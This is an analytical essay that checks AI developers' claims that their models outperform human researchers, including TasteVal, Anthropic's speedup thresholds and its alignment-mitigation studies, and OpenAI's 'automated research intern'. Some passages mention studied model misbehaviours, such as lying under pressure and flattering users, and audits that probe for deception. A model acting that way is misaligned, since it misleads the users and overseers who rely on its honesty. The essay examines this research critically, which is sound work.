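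The tasks also didn't call for original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, with web access to look for precedents. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component without precedent in the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered the structure of a published component. So the models beat people who were also recombining known methods. A researcher's rare new idea may be worth more than many such combinations, and TasteVal has no example of one from the models or the experts.

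### How others have read the result

Press reports have mostly repeated the numbers, though some add useful cautions. Exame warns that 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times better than a researcher at any kind of research, and lists tasks the models didn't have to do, such as choosing a scientific problem or training a successor. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought forward his forecast for self-improving AI partly because of TasteVal. Anthropic makes the winning model, so his reaction isn't independent support for the result.

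Some readers have stretched the claim to cover all of research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses of "experimental research taste" as evidence that AI has passed a human expert baseline in directing its own research. TasteVal's models directed experiments, but Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. The distinction matters in Hall and Myers's own field, where they found that new models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

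Models may also be worse than experts at judging other people's plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people and 50% for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, and it scores agreement with the researchers whether or not the proposal they preferred would have worked better. TasteVal is stronger on that point because it scores the outcome of the experiments. Still, a model that outperforms experts when it can test its ideas may be much weaker when it has to choose between proposals without running experiments.

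In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", citing early evidence from Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval. That doesn't contradict TasteVal, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is only one part of AI research and development.

### The strongest claim the study supports

On seven ML tasks with a clear, fast score and a budget of 40 H100 hours, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 matched or slightly beat the best attempt by a few specialists. The specialists had the same AI programmer but no AI help with their decisions. The Opus 5.5 attempt cost about 3% as much as one specialist's attempt.

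## AI developers' comparisons with human researchers, checked

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited specialists for TasteVal and described how those specialists worked. AI developers' comparisons get more attention but usually disclose less about the human researchers. Anthropic claims that its models speed up training code far more than a skilled researcher would in a day, and that they devise better safety training than 28 experienced researchers. OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", although no human intern attempted the same tasks.

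### A 52-fold speedup and a fourfold yardstick

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model on a CPU and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×, and concludes that Claude is now "superhuman" at this part of research.

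The 4× comes from Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models. In the May 2025 card for Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold at "a reference expert solution that achieves 4× speedup" but didn't say how many hours that would take a person. In the late 2025 card for Opus 4.5, it considered a 4× speedup to represent "4–8 human-effort hours". By June 2026, those hours were being described as the time a skilled researcher would need.

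The human baseline appears to be a single program. Anthropic doesn't report who wrote it, whether the author already knew the code or had AI help, or whether anyone timed the work. The Opus 4.5 card describes the hours for a similar task as estimates, so these are probably estimates too. Anthropic also doesn't report how long Mythos Preview worked or what the attempt cost.

Speedups multiply, so the model's 52× speedup doesn't make it 13 times as good as a researcher who reaches 4×. A 4× speedup is two doublings and a 52× speedup is 5.7, so a person who kept doubling the speed at a steady rate would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52×. Progress probably slows as the easy improvements run out. On the related task of speeding up a kernel (a small program that does heavy arithmetic), Anthropic estimates that a person reaches 4× after about one hour and 200× after eight, so each doubling after the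 first two takes about two and a half times as long. With the same slowdown, a person would need 22 to 45 hours, or about three to six working days, to reach 52× on the training program. This is a guess based on estimates, and perhaps few people could reach 52× at all, but a human baseline that stops at eight hours isn't enough to tell how far ahead the model is.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and isn't a real-world training speedup. METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun illustrates the effect of the starting code. People had already been improving that program for almost two years, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it only about 1.5% faster.

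The same footnote calls the comparison with a skilled human "like-for-like". That is fair for the comparison between models, which all took the same test, but doubtful for a comparison with a reference solution of unknown origin. The test does show fast progress between models, which in a year went from scoring below one expert solution to far above it, on code that left plenty of room for improvement.

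### Human hours as a safety threshold

Anthropic originally used the 4× figure to help decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. Its safety policy at the time defined a level at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Low scores on a set of ML tasks counted as evidence that a model was below this level. The Opus 4.5 card gives human effort estimates for most of the tasks.

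| Task | Score | Estimated human effort | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 200× | 8 hours | 252× (best run) |
| Forecast a time series, easy version | Error of 5.8 | 4 hours | 5.66 (best run) |
| Write software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 (best run) |
| Speed up language-model training | 4× | 4–8 hours | 16.5× |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 (best run) |
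| Write a compiler for an unusual language | 90% of the complex tests | 40 hours | 69% |

At least four of the six results are the model's best run, which gives the model an advantage if it is compared with a single expert's solution. On the text-game task, the model's average score was below the threshold. On a harder version of the forecasting task, even its best run had a larger error than the human baseline (5.71 against 5.3).

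An easy human standard does little harm in a safety test. If a good engineer really needs only two hours to reach 4×, the model passes the threshold and gets closer scrutiny from Anthropic sooner. But when the company uses the same 4× to show that a model is superhuman, an easy standard exaggerates the result. Nothing in the cards suggests that Anthropic designed the figure for that use.

Anthropic did test people on some of the biology tasks in the Opus 4.5 card. On a subset of bioinformatics tasks, experts with relevant doctorates scored 0.623 and the model scored 0.732. A similar trial on the ML tasks would have replaced most of the estimates in the table with measurements.

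Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the thresholds, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out. It then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used Claude Code intensively. Half reported that the model had at least doubled their productivity, but none believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The productivity figures are weak evidence, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The answers about automation are more useful, because the respondents know what the job involves. But they work for the company whose model is under review, and no entry-level researcher did the same work for comparison.

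Later cards rely on other comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its AI research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 but "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic's own staff are the right comparison if the concern is that AI will speed up research there, but a judgement about whether a model could replace them provides no figures for outsiders to recalculate.

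### Choosing a better next step than the researcher

*When AI builds itself* also compares Claude's research judgement with that of Anthropic's researchers. The company searched records of real work with Claude Code from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

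The researchers in Anthropic's comparison were doing their ordinary jobs with their usual tools, which is true of few other baselines. But Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, which is the opposite of comparing a model with the best of several people. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

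Together, the two results give a rough estimate for a representative sample. If a share q of all decisions were detours, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of cases. That exceeds half only if q is above 68%, which would mean researchers go wrong about two times in three. The 20% covers several models, and Mythos Preview may have done somewhat better. Even so, the test supports the claim that newer models give better advice when a researcher is about to go wrong, but it is poor evidence that their judgement is better overall.

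### Ideas from 28 researchers, tested without revision

Anthropic has twice compared agents with people on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that their agents "outperform human researchers". The task was to find ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents reached 97%.

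The agents worked much longer than the two people they were compared with. The Decoder reports that there were nine agents, and *When AI builds itself* puts their total at 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours. At $150 an hour, $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of a researcher's time, so the agents weren't obviously cheaper. Anthropic concedes that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. The study shows that many agents with a clear score to aim at got much further than two people did in a week, but it doesn't show that they would beat two people given ten times as long.

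The second comparison, from August 2026, used far more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw each method's score, read one another's results and tried again.

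Chen and colleagues recruited their human participants through Surge AI, a company that supplies vetted experts. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each chose the problem they felt most confident about and was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every proposal. Chen and colleagues mention no bonus for high scores, and they report the time limit but not the hours participants spent.

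The main difference is that the people submitted written plans and never ran an experiment. Chen and colleagues implemented each plan, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the result. The person who wrote the best human proposal on deception called the training settings "starting values to tune", and could have changed them after a bad result if they had been running the experiment.

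The scoring rule makes a first attempt especially risky, though an agent that scored zero could try another method. A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 60% and 50% of the gap on two benchmarks but makes the third slightly worse gets zero. Methods that damage the model's general abilities are also disqualified. On three of the seven problems that people chose, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

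The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and their search overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents tried about 150 methods per problem, while people submitted about four. If both sides' ideas were equally good and scores followed a bell curve, the best of four would be expected to score about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents' methods weren't independent draws, since each built on the last, so this calculation shows only that the number of tries alone could produce a large gap.

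The result also depends on which human number is used. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, on average across several runs, while six researchers closed 20% on average. This compares the average of Claude's best methods with the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also states that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. This implies that the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether the 20% means percent or percentage points, and that the other five would have averaged only 10% to 12%. So one researcher, without running anything, achieved most of the gain that took the agents about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that the best human idea and the agents' best method for deception use the same core mechanism.

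Even the remaining lead may not mean a safer model, because the comparison used benchmarks that the agents had been optimizing. Chen and colleagues audited a few of the agents' methods by having another model try to provoke deception in new situations. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the winning method scored 5.7 and one from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The audit covered only four methods for each of two problems, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the last few points on the benchmarks add little safety.

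Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is easier to interpret, because the agents in both groups could test and revise their ideas. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a human idea first and could then change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, which is fairly good evidence that these agents don't need a person's idea to start from. The experiment doesn't show how a person would do with the agents' 48 hours and 150 tries.

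Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness, which is that people couldn't revise their submissions. Chen and colleagues write that for this reason "we do not treat this as a direct comparison". They interpret the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also concede that researchers at frontier laboratories might have had better incentives, more resources and more time. Yet their conclusion states that the agents' methods outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, "typically within one working day", and readers who see only that sentence will take it as a direct comparison.

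The claim about cost is stronger. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model charges, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, excluding GPUs and monitoring. A single idea from a human researcher could cost $1,200. Agents are a cheap way to get many candidate fixes if a laboratory has a benchmark it trusts.

Outsiders could run the missing comparison because Anthropic has released the agents' software. Hiring two researchers for each of the seven problems, with 48 hours each and the same scores to learn from, would cost about $100,000 in wages at the rate Anthropic paid.

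### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI's evidence that it has built an AI research intern includes no human participants. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

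The definition sets no minimum success rate. METR measures time horizons at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, so by that measure their horizon on OpenAI's own research would be at most a few hours. The agents may well complete some tasks that would take a person days, which is enough to meet the definition, but a manager would expect an intern to be more dependable.

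OpenAI uses the estimated time a human would take as a proxy for task difficulty, but doesn't identify who made the estimates or which human they meant. That matters because METR's contractors took about ten times as long as the maintainers of the same code. If the estimator had a newcomer in mind, many of the "four-to-eight-hour" tasks would take OpenAI's own researchers less than an hour. An AI agent judged whether each task succeeded, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were excluded. OpenAI doesn't report how often a person checked these judgements.

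Tasks count as successes even if a human helped the agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If 35 of 100 such tasks succeed, at most 17 succeed without help. This ceiling is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same months. OpenAI counts interventions but doesn't define them or report how long they took. Typing one line of encouragement and spending two hours finding the agent's mistake would each count as one intervention. In the second case, the agent would save at most six hours on an eight-hour task.

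By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, an article for Fortune, describes this as "more than three days of research output" per human day. But running time doesn't measure output, since an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. Kahn also writes that the four-to-eight-hour tasks "took agents" that long, but the hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

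Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and that success rates are hard to validate. It says it is publishing its methods partly to help the field develop shared standards. As of early October, no outside group appears to have checked its figures or repeated Anthropic's comparisons. OpenAI's tasks and records are internal, so outsiders could not check its figures without its cooperation.

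OpenAI's evidence supports a narrower claim, that its researchers now hand a large amount of work to agents, which succeed more often than they did in January but often need help. The agents could still be working at an intern's level, because human interns need help too. OpenAI could test this by giving real interns a random sample of the same tasks and counting the time researchers spend helping the interns and the agents. Twenty tasks of about six hours each, at $100 an hour, would cost about $12,000.
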